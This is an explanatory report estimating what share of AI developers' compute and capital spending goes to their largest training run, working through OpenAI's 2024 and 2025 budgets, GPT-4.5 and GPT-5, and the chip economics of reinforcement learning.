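# How much of an AI developer's capital spending goes to its largest training run

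## What counts as spending on one training run

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working AI model. During the run, the network processes a large body of data, and its billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, are changed step by step until its outputs become useful. A run for one of the largest language models uses tens of thousands of specialized processors for several months. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google and Amazon have their own designs, the TPU and Trainium. In this report, "chips" means all of these processors.

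Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI computing, and many of the public estimates of training costs come from it. The price of a data center can differ from the price of a model trained there by a factor of ten or more, because the chips outlast the training run, do other work before and after it, and in many cases belong to a company other than the developer. People often confuse the two prices.

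### What else the chips do

Training a language model has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its scores guide further changes to its parameters. A final training run is both stages for one model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this definition, and counts the base model's training once when a company has released both a base model and a refined version of it. A developer's largest run is its most expensive final training run in a given period, usually a year.

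Before that run begins, a developer uses many chips to test ideas at small and medium scale, generate artificial training data, and train models it never releases. Some of the experiments are rehearsals for the final run, which Epoch AI says are usually called "derisking runs". A developer's research compute consists of all this work plus the final runs. Denain and Wu divide the cost of all the final runs behind a company's released models by the cost of its research compute, so their percentages are an upper limit on the largest single run's share.

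*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, with 2.2 as the middle value. The evidence behind this range was thin and rather mixed. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at least 14% of the computing fell outside the main run, counting only the smaller versions. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model from a research collaboration, the smaller models took about 63%. The Meta team that built OPT-175B put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. The multiplier also covers only one model at a time, whereas a company also pays for research that leads to no released model. Denain and Wu's company-wide estimates exceed a factor of four at each of the three developers they examined.

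Developers also use computing for inference, which means running a trained model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference, with a larger share going to research the year before. A run that took 20% of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 would therefore have taken about 10% of its total compute. Published percentages often don't make clear which total they refer to, so a reader can misjudge a run's share by a factor of two.

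### Capital spending, and rent for the same chips

Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company spends in a year on assets that last for several years. For an AI developer, these are chips, the servers that hold them, network equipment, buildings and power equipment. Accountants spread the price of each asset over its expected life, and each year's portion is that year's depreciation.

Colossus, the data center complex near Memphis that xAI opened in September 2024, shows how much capital spending and depreciation can differ in the same year. xAI spent $6 billion of capital on it in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a life of six years, which makes depreciation $1 billion a year, or roughly $300 million for 2024 because the equipment only started running in September.

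OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The cloud company records its hardware purchases as capital spending, while the AI developer records the rent as an operating expense, a cost of the current year like wages. Over time, the rent covers what the cloud company spent on the chips, plus electricity, upkeep, interest and a profit.

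Adding a cloud company's capital spending to the rent a developer pays it counts the same chips twice. Suppose a cloud company buys a cluster (a set of chips wired together to work on one job) for $10 billion and rents it to a developer for $4 billion a year. The sum is $14 billion in the first year and $26 billion over four years, but the cluster cost only $10 billion. Adding Nvidia's revenue from the sale would count the same money a third time.

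In May 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, agreed to rent all of the first Colossus data center and part of the second to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Chips that were part of xAI's capital spending in 2024 are now also part of Anthropic's compute bill, at a different price. In other deals the owner is neither a developer nor a cloud company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company, AI XPV Platform, that exists only to borrow from investors, buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Investors have committed $34.5 billion of debt to it. Adding up only the large cloud companies' capital spending would miss that purchase, while adding Anthropic's lease payments to the purchase would count the same chips twice.

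For a developer that rents its chips, "share of capital spending" has to be adapted. One can divide the run's rental price by the year's rent, or estimate what the chips cost their owner and divide the run's portion of that cost by the owner's capital spending. Either works, as long as the numerator and denominator are both rents or both purchase costs.

### Amortized cost

Amortized cost is the part of a cluster's purchase price that belongs to a run, in proportion to the share of the cluster's working life that the run uses. In the simplest version the price spreads evenly over the years. Take a $10 billion cluster with a life of four years, or 1,460 days, and a run that uses all of it for 100 days:

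$10 billion × 100 ÷ 1,460 ≈ $0.68 billion

The run's share excludes electricity and staff. The other $9.3 billion covers the chips' use on the remaining 1,360 days of their four-year life. If the chips last six years instead, the run's share falls to about $0.46 billion.

Cottier and colleagues use a slightly different rule, because chips lose value mainly through the arrival of better ones, and that loss is steepest at the start. Their hardware loses about 28% of its remaining value each year, the rate at which newer GPUs improve in performance per dollar. The calculation first finds what a chip is worth on the day the run starts, and then charges the run for the value lost while it lasts:

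amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. The factor 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value, using a straight-line approximation that is good enough for runs much shorter than a year. If the $10 billion is all for hardware, the rule gives $0.88 billion for a 100-day run on a new cluster and $0.64 billion for the same run a year later, so the even four-year spread is a fair shortcut. Moving the depreciation rate across its plausible range shifted the team's estimates by only 10 to 15% on average. The number of chip-hours is a much larger source of uncertainty, since outsiders often know it only to within a factor of three.

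GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is the paper's best-known case. The training hardware cost about $800 million to buy, roughly twenty times the run's amortized cost, which was about $40 million including energy.

The figure includes energy, which averaged 9% of the cost across the models in the study, but excludes staff, buildings, cooling, power equipment and interest on loans. For the four models whose full development cost the team estimated, researchers and engineers made up 29 to 49% of the total, including their equity. A company's capex does include buildings and power equipment, so dividing an amortized cost of this kind by total capex somewhat understates the run's share.

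The 2024 study found that the cost of the most expensive training run was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, which would bring it to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database with data to July 2026, found that the most expensive run on record had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. The earlier trend would have put it at about eighteen times. Growth may have slowed, but it is equally possible that the biggest recent runs are missing from the data, since Epoch AI has had little information on the training of closed models since early 2025.

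### Rental price

The other way to price a run is to ask what its chip-hours would cost on the rental market. If the size of the cluster and the length of the run are known, the chip-hours follow at once. More often the starting point is an estimate of the run's size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performed. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars like this:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilization × 3,600)

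rental price = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The rated speed is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. No training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the fraction of the rated speed that chips achieve, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

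Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for large runs in 2023 and 2024, is rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization it performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 2.53 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish in 98 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $140 million.

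The last two inputs are uncertain. With 50% utilization and a price of $1.50, the same run costs $84 million; with 30% and $3, it costs $281 million. Reinforcement learning widens the range further, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which keeps the chips far less busy than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilization for this stage in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about the real figure. At 5%, a reinforcement learning stage of 10²⁵ FLOP takes as many chip-hours as 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training at 40%, so a developer can spend heavily on post-training that adds little to the FLOP count.

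The price per hour depends on who is paying, and when. Epoch AI's documentation puts Meta's price at $1.20 to $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour under its long cloud contracts of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is computing capacity with the same rated speed as one H100.) Google, which uses its own TPUs and has no cloud company's profit to cover, may have paid less than $1. Rents rose in 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an hourly price of $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October, against a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. The 70 million chip-hours above would cost $192 million at the first price and $248 million at the second. Higher rents make a run more expensive without adding chip-hours. But if a tenant pays the new price on all its chips, its yearly rent rises in proportion, and the run's share of that rent hardly changes.

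In Cottier and colleagues' data, rental estimates were on average about twice as high as amortized ones. A hypothetical 100-day run on all of the Colossus cluster gives a similar ratio. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Colossus with 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware. With that hardware amortized over four years, the run would cost $0.48 billion. Renting the same 480 million chip-hours at $2 each would cost $0.96 billion.

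Cottier and colleagues think amortized cost is closer than rental price to what developers of the largest models pay, since those developers own their chips or have private agreements below the public price. Their checks against reported costs are less clear. For BLOOM, the reported budget implies about $1.2 million for the final run, between the amortized estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. For OPT-175B, the training log implies $1.98 million, above both the amortized estimate of $0.7 million and the rental estimate of $1.5 million. Two runs, both small by current standards, are weak evidence. But the amortized estimate was too low both times, as one would expect for a developer that rents its chips, because the rent includes the owner's margin. For OpenAI and Anthropic, rental price seems the better guide, preferably at the rates in long contracts.

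### Three ratios

Even with a good estimate of the cost, "the share that went to the largest run" can mean at least three things. Suppose a developer buys $20 billion of chips on January 1. These are its only chips, and they last four years. Later that year, it trains a model on half of them for three months.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chips | chips in the run ÷ all chips | 50% |
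| Share of chip-hours | ½ of the chips × ¼ of the year | 12.5% |
| Run cost over annual capital spending | $0.625 billion ÷ $20 billion | 3.1% |

A company can be using half its chips to train a new model even if the model cost 3% of the year's capital spending.

A training run's share of a growing company's chips depends heavily on when it is measured. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. A run on 100,000 of them from January to March 2025 would have occupied 26% of the fleet on its first day, but the same number of chips made up less than 6% of the fleet by December. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, the run would have used just under 3% of the year's chip-hours.

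Share of chip-hours is the steadiest of these measures and does not depend on prices, but it counts all hours equally. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, as Denain and Wu point out, while engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy, so a final run with a tenth of the year's chip-hours may well perform more than a tenth of the year's arithmetic.

A run's cost as a share of annual capital spending depends on how quickly the developer's chip purchases are growing. If the imaginary developer had bought its $20 billion of chips evenly over four years, at $5 billion a year, the same $0.625 billion run would cost 12.5% of annual capital spending, which equals its share of the chip-hours. When purchases are growing quickly, the percentage is lower because most of a year's capital spending pays for work the chips will do in later years. Epoch AI reports that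 the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that rate, if chips last four years, one year's depreciation is between 40 and 55% of that year's purchases, depending on how early in the year the chips arrive. A run that uses an eighth of the chip-hours then costs about 5 to 7% of capital spending.

Mixing rental and purchase prices can change the answer as much as any of the factors above. For the hypothetical 100-day run on Colossus, the amortized cost is 7% of the hardware's purchase price. The rental price, which includes electricity and the owner's profit, is 14% of the purchase price.

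## OpenAI in 2024: a $400 million run within $7 billion of compute

OpenAI's most expensive known training run of 2024 produced GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the final run cost about $400 million, in a year when OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing. Both figures are rents for chips in Microsoft's data centers, so it is fair to divide the first by the second. OpenAI has not published either figure. The $400 million is calculated from the likely size of a cluster, and the $7 billion combines leaked documents with a guess about accounting.

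### The $7 billion bill

In September 2024 OpenAI gave investors financial documents, which journalists at The Information and The New York Times reported on. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was amortizing over "multiple years". Part of each figure was a forecast, because the year had a quarter left.

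The $1 billion is one year's share of a larger cost, which Epoch AI guessed OpenAI was spreading over two years. In that case, the company used $2 billion of such computing in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of research compute in the broad sense, and inference brings the total to $6.8 billion. Research compute would be $4 billion if OpenAI didn't spread the cost at all, and $6 billion if it spread the cost over three years.

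Epoch AI merges the training and research items because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. The $3 billion for "training" must include much more than the final runs of released models, which cost about $500 million by Epoch AI's estimate. Using the $3 billion as the cost of OpenAI's models that year would therefore overstate it by a factor of about six, unless there were very expensive runs that the public never heard of.

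Epoch AI checked the total only roughly. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 and was losing a lot of money, which fits a computing bill of around $6 billion. OpenAI's leaked audited accounts allow a tighter check. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, by the technology writer Zitron, gives research and development expenses of $7.81 billion for 2024. That includes salaries, so research compute should be well below it. The leaked figures don't split the 2024 amount, but in 2025 Microsoft received 55% of OpenAI's research and development spending. The same share in 2024 would be $4.3 billion. Payments to Microsoft may leave out some of the 2025 computing, so the $5 billion estimate for research compute looks about right.

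The inference figure is less certain. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, Zitron reports from other leaked documents that OpenAI's inference on Microsoft's cloud cost $3.77 billion in 2024, about twice the amount in the investor documents. The quarterly cost rose from $547 million in the first quarter to $1.47 billion in the fourth. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* notes that nobody has officially confirmed these figures. The $3.77 billion also exceeds OpenAI's audited "cost of revenue" for 2024, which was $2.65 billion and should include most of what the company spent on serving customers.

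One possible explanation is that some of this inference was research. Researchers also run trained models to generate training data or to produce the rollouts (attempts at tasks) that reinforcement learning needs. The cloud provider could count such work as inference while OpenAI's accountants count it as research and development. The 2025 figures also suggest this. Inference through September came to $8.67 billion, about $2 billion more than the full-year costs that OpenAI's accounts attribute to Microsoft outside research and development. If the two leaks describe the same costs, OpenAI counted at least that much inference as research and development. The $5 billion may therefore already include some of the disputed 2024 inference.

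An older report seems to conflict with Epoch AI's account of GPT-4.5. Willison (2024) quotes The Information's July estimate of $4 billion for inference, which came from a person who knew the cluster OpenAI rented from Microsoft. The cluster had the equivalent of 350,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100, and 290,000 of them were running ChatGPT. The other 60,000 had the rated speed of about 19,000 H100s, less than half of the smallest cluster Epoch AI considers likely for GPT-4.5, whose training was probably under way that month. Either the source was describing only part of OpenAI's capacity, or one of the two accounts is wrong.

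All of these totals leave out the inference that Microsoft paid for when it used OpenAI's models, under license, in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. Epoch AI thinks this spending was significant, though perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill.

### The $400 million run

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations, so it priced the chip-hours directly. The calculation needs three inputs:

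| Input | Low estimate | High estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 | Satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days | A probable start in May 2024 and end in September |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | The usual market rate of about $2 |

The low and high estimates are 10th and 90th percentiles. Epoch AI gives each input a one-in-ten chance of being below the range and the same chance of being above it. The middle values, taken as geometric means because the ranges are lopsided, reproduce the published result:

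63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

If the three inputs vary independently, these ranges imply an 80% chance that the true cost was between about $200 million and $750 million. Cluster size accounts for roughly half of that uncertainty. The dates only loosely constrain the length of the run, because "May to September" can mean anything from 93 to 153 days.

Microsoft paid far more than $400 million for the cluster. Pilz and colleagues' figures for xAI's Colossus imply a hardware cost of $35,000 per chip, or about $2.2 billion for 63,000 chips. A 122-day run uses about a twelfth of a four-year working life, so its amortized cost would be around $185 million, a little under half the rental price.

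The other models were much cheaper to train. Epoch AI estimated the number of operations (FLOP) and converted it into dollars using standard assumptions of 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. It estimated that GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024, took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $14 million to $70 million. The estimate for Sora Turbo, a video generator, ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could have cost between $1.4 million and $140 million. For o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training added 1% to 30% to the compute used to train their base models.

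That last assumption may make the cost estimate too low, because chip utilization is low in reinforcement learning. At the top of the range, the reasoning models would have cost about $11 million at 40% utilization but about $86 million at 5%. Even the higher amount is under 2% of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

Epoch AI compared its figure for OpenAI's 2024 spending with the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. Denain and Wu, who later used the same rule for other companies, explain that a developer pays for a model's computing several months before the public sees it. The choice of dates matters because GPT-4.5 used its compute in 2024 but came out in 2025, so a count of models released in 2024 would have missed it. The other final runs together cost less than $100 million, or about 2% of research compute.

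A fixed delay of one quarter is still crude. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so OpenAI may have paid for some of its training in 2023. GPT-4.1 and the finished version of o3 came out in April 2025, just outside the window, although OpenAI probably did some of the work on them in 2024.

### Six, eight or ten percent

GPT-4.5's final run took about 8% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and about 6% of its total compute. The final runs of all released models together took 9.6% of research compute, the figure Denain and Wu use in their comparison, or about 7% of the total. The 8% and 9.6% figures are close because GPT-4.5 accounted for more than four-fifths of OpenAI's spending on final runs. They would be further apart in a year with several large models of similar size.

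These shares are of a whole year's spending, but the run lasted only about four months. During that time it cost about $3.2 million a day, which was nearly a quarter of OpenAI's average daily spending on research compute that year ($13.7 million) and about a sixth of its average daily spending on all compute ($18.6 million).

### The other $4.5 billion

The remaining $4.5 billion comes from subtraction, and no document lists what it paid for. Besides the usual experiments, data generation and training of unreleased models, it must include failed runs, runs OpenAI stopped early, and time when rented chips sat idle between jobs. The data don't show how much went to each.

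Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes the finding under the heading "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Two-thirds of the $6.8 billion went to something other than inference and the final runs of released models. Experiments made up more than half of the total only if they cost over $3.4 billion, which would leave less than $1.1 billion of that two-thirds for everything else. That may well be the case, but a few large abandoned runs and a big data-generation effort could have cost $1.1 billion.

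Preparation for GPT-4.5 probably explains only a modest part of the remainder. Cottier and colleagues put a model's whole development at 1.2 to 4 times its final run, which would mean that the experiments and rehearsals for GPT-4.5 cost between $80 million and $1.2 billion, with a middle value of $480 million. Even $1.2 billion would leave more than $3 billion for other work. Some of that will have gone into methods that OpenAI used in later models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that the company expected its spending on research compute to grow to about $9 billion in 2025.

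### How far the share could move

If GPT-4.5 cost more than Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI's total compute bill is still the same, so the extra money comes out of the unexplained remainder and the run's share rises in proportion. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Largest run | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | $0.4 billion | 8% | 6% |
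| GPT-4.5 cost half as much | $0.2 billion | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 cost twice as much | $0.8 billion | 16% | 12% |
| OpenAI did not spread its research item over several years | $0.4 billion | 10% | 7% |
| OpenAI spread it over three years | $0.4 billion | 7% | 5% |
| Inference cost $3.8 billion | $0.4 billion | 8% | 5% |
| An unreleased model's run cost $1 billion | $1.0 billion | 20% | 15% |

The cost of the run matters far more than the disputes over accounting and inference. A cost of $800 million is just outside the 80% range and would take about 100,000 H100s running for 157 days at the middle price. That is possible, but only if the cluster size and the duration are both near the top of what Epoch AI considers likely.

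The 6% may be too low, because the run and the total bill may use different prices. Epoch AI prices GPT-4.5's compute at about $2.12 per chip-hour. If OpenAI's fleet tripled during 2024 to reach Epoch AI's year-end figure of 386,000 H100-equivalents, it averaged about 234,000 over the year, and a bill of $6.8 billion works out at about $3.30 per chip-hour. The assumed tripling matches the growth rate in the title of You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI's 3x*, though that rate refers to spending rather than fleet size.

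At that price, GPT-4.5's run would have cost about $610 million, or 12% of research compute spending and 9% of total compute spending. But the bill may include storage and other services besides chips, and the number of chips is an estimate. OpenAI may also have paid less for new H100s in one huge cluster than for the rest of its capacity. The calculation is too rough to replace Epoch AI's figure, but it makes 9% of total compute spending as plausible as 6%.

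A large unreleased run would change the answer most. If OpenAI spent $400 million training a second model that it never released, the largest run's share of research compute would stay at 8%, but the share for all full-scale runs would rise from about 10% to 18%. Only a run bigger than GPT-4.5's would raise the largest run's share. Denain and Wu doubt that hidden models matter much, because companies probably either release their largest models or build their private products on the same base models. But their argument covers models that customers use, so it doesn't rule out a run that failed or produced a model OpenAI considered too weak to sell.

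The supply of chips limits how large a training run for an unreleased model could have been. At $2.12 per H100-hour, a $1 billion run needs 100,000 H100s for about 196 days, and OpenAI would have had to fit that into the same year as GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5's cluster had spent October to December training an unreleased model, that run would have cost about $300 million, and GPT-4.5's would still have been the largest.

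## GPT-5: a smaller final run on a larger research budget

OpenAI expected its spending on research compute to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Its main release of 2025 was GPT-5, in August, but the final training run for GPT-5 very likely used fewer operations than the $400 million run for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT model had used more training compute than the one before it, with a roughly hundredfold increase between whole-numbered versions.

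OpenAI has not published the size of either run, so Epoch AI's argument is indirect. It says that a new kind of post-training had made smaller models competitive, and that OpenAI had neither the time nor the computing power to apply it to a very large one.

### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model

Until about September 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning models such as o1 then showed how much developers could gain from more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods allowed developers to cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training now achieves what previously took $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and depends on the test. The $200 million is an illustrative round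 number, half of Epoch AI's estimate elsewhere for GPT-4.5.

Pre-training alone had also begun to give disappointing results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* recounts that OpenAI scaled pre-training up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

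Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs and a large stock of good practice tasks, and each trial is slower and more expensive on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and many people had expected a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023.

A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a small model on the large one's outputs. But OpenAI would still have had to pay to train the large model first, so serving costs may have mattered more than Epoch AI suggests.

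Chips were scarce too. Another hundredfold increase in training compute would have meant a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have had to use about half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also needed chips for users and experiments. The share may have been higher. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million H100-hours, or 325,000 H100s for 90 days, and Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2024. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would have cost $1.4 billion, about 16% of the spending planned for research compute in 2025. OpenAI could perhaps have found the money, but early in the year it didn't have enough chips for both the run and much else.

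### How reinforcement learning uses chips

In pre-training, the model learns from text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, it first has to produce the text. One cycle works like this:

1. The developer selects tasks with results that a grader can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming jobs with tests.
2. The model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at each task. One can be a page of reasoning or hours of work with a code editor and other software.
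3. The grader scores each rollout. It may be a program that runs the tests, or another AI model that compares the result with a list of requirements.
4. The training software changes the model's parameters, so that the choices made in good rollouts become more likely and those made in bad ones less likely.
5. The chips that generate rollouts receive the new parameters, and the next cycle begins.

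In one common version of step 4, the size and direction of the change depend on how a rollout did compared with other attempts at the same task:

advantage = score − average score on that task

If two of eight attempts succeed and success scores 1, the average is 0.25. The two successful attempts get an advantage of +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens in 92% of groups of eight when the model solves a task 1% of the time. Hard tasks therefore require the model to generate many attempts for each group it can learn from.

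Generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. So if the developer trains on every rollout, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. If the developer discards nine in ten rollouts, generation accounts for about three-quarters.

Generation takes an even larger share of the chips' time, because it uses them inefficiently. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. An H100 can perform roughly 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With parameters stored in two bytes each, a single rollout requires only about one operation per byte, so the chip runs at 0.3% of its rated speed. Generating 30 rollouts together raises this to about 10%, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each rollout also needs memory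 for the intermediate results of its earlier tokens, which limits how many can share a chip. Pre-training avoids this inefficiency because the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

Chips also spend a good deal of time waiting, because some rollouts run much longer than others and a model that is testing software has to wait for the software to run. If utilization is 5 to 10% during generation and 40% during parameter updates, generation takes 57 to 73% of the chip-hours even when no rollout is wasted. Utilization over the whole cycle is then 15 to 23%, which overlaps the upper end of Denain and Wu's range of 5 to 20%.

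H100-equivalents don't capture this difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines them by a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which has little to do with how fast the chip reads memory. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI also accounted for memory and the links between chips, it found that the world's capacity for inference by AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while rated speed had grown 2.6-fold. Rollouts have benefited from the same improvement, so a fleet's capacity for reinforcement learning may have grown faster than its total in H100-equivalents.

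SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes the infrastructure needs of this kind of training as quite different from those of pre-training. One difference is location. In pre-training, the chips have to combine their results every few seconds, exchanging data comparable in size to the model itself, so developers prefer to keep them at one site with very fast connections. Chips that generate rollouts can be far away. Sending a new copy of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters to a distant data center takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, and a 20,000-token rollout comes back as a fraction of a megabyte. The distant chips can keep generating while the new copy arrives, though some rollouts will then come from a slightly outdated model.

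Any group of chips with enough memory to hold the model can generate rollouts, including older chips or chips from another manufacturer, though the developer has to correct for small rounding differences between them. An outside estimate that prices a single cluster, as Epoch AI's did for GPT-4.5, could therefore miss a large part of the cost of a run whose rollouts came from several other sites.

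### Inference inside training

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. At deployment, the model's output goes to a user, and every new question adds to the cost. During training, the output is used to improve a model, so the developer pays for it once and the improvement stays in the model's parameters.

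AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is Ord's clearest example. In each round the program played 25,000 games against itself, calling its neural network thousands of times to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the outcome of that search directly, and the improved network played the next round. Nearly all the inference in that process was part of training. Ord also mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 with many runs of o1.

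Inference for research and inference for customers look alike on a cloud bill. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI, split evenly between research and serving customers. Reclassifying the $2 billion of inference that OpenAI apparently booked as research would lower research's share to 38% and raise the other to 62%. Classification also affects the estimated cost of a single run, which will be too low if it is based on "training" costs and the run's rollouts are booked as inference.

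Shared base models make it even harder to say where one run begins and ends. If a developer spends $300 million pre-training a base model and then $100 million on post-training for each of three models built from it, it has spent $600 million on final runs. Each model's run cost $400 million including the base, but adding those three figures gives $1.2 billion because it counts the base three times. Denain and Wu's rule avoids this error.

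Now suppose that the developer refines a single model three times and releases each version. The total is still $600 million, but the third version builds on all of that spending, so the largest run could reasonably be counted as $600 million. Counting each update as a new run might instead give $400 million for the first version and $100 million for each of the others. Outsiders often can't tell which of these histories produced three models released a few months apart.

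Epoch AI raises the similar question of whether a small model's training compute should include the training of a larger model that wrote some of its data. If GPT-4.5 had written some of GPT-5's data, for instance, including GPT-4.5's training would make GPT-5 the larger project of the two. Denain and Wu's definition of a final run excludes both the other model's training and the data generation, but includes rollouts from the model being trained.

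### What GPT-5's run may have cost

GPT-5 could have used half as many operations as GPT-4.5 and still have cost more to train. At 40% utilization, GPT-4.5's likely cluster and schedule correspond to about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-5 had taken half of that, and the whole run had been as efficient as pre-training, it would have cost about $190 million at the price Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, or 2% of the $9 billion. But if a quarter of the operations had been reinforcement learning at 5% utilization, the run would have cost about $530 million, or 6%.

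Both results are below the 8% of research compute that went to GPT-4.5's run in 2024. But they depend on an invented size, and OpenAI may have trained something larger in 2025 that it released later or not at all.

Reinforcement learning's share of the total matters most here, and outsiders know very little about it. Trade reports agree that it is growing. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the leading developers as intensely focused on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several of them, said in February 2026 that most of its work was now for reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). But orders from one data supplier may be a poor guide to how developers use their chips.

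The most specific claim concerns Cursor, which makes a code editor. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute in reinforcement learning than its base model took in pre-training. *Post-Training Is the Moat* concludes that post-training now exceeds pre-training at the leading developers. Cursor's disclosure can't support that conclusion, because a company that needs a model only for programming has good reason to train a modest base model heavily on programming tasks. OpenAI's general-purpose models may have a very different balance.

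Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in roughly eight months. Four more months at that rate would make the whole run more than five times as large. Epoch AI therefore expected the period of gains from little extra compute to end within about a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It also noted that the forecast could fail, for example if developers ran short of good text for pre-training or practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

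### The fleet and the bill in 2025 and 2026

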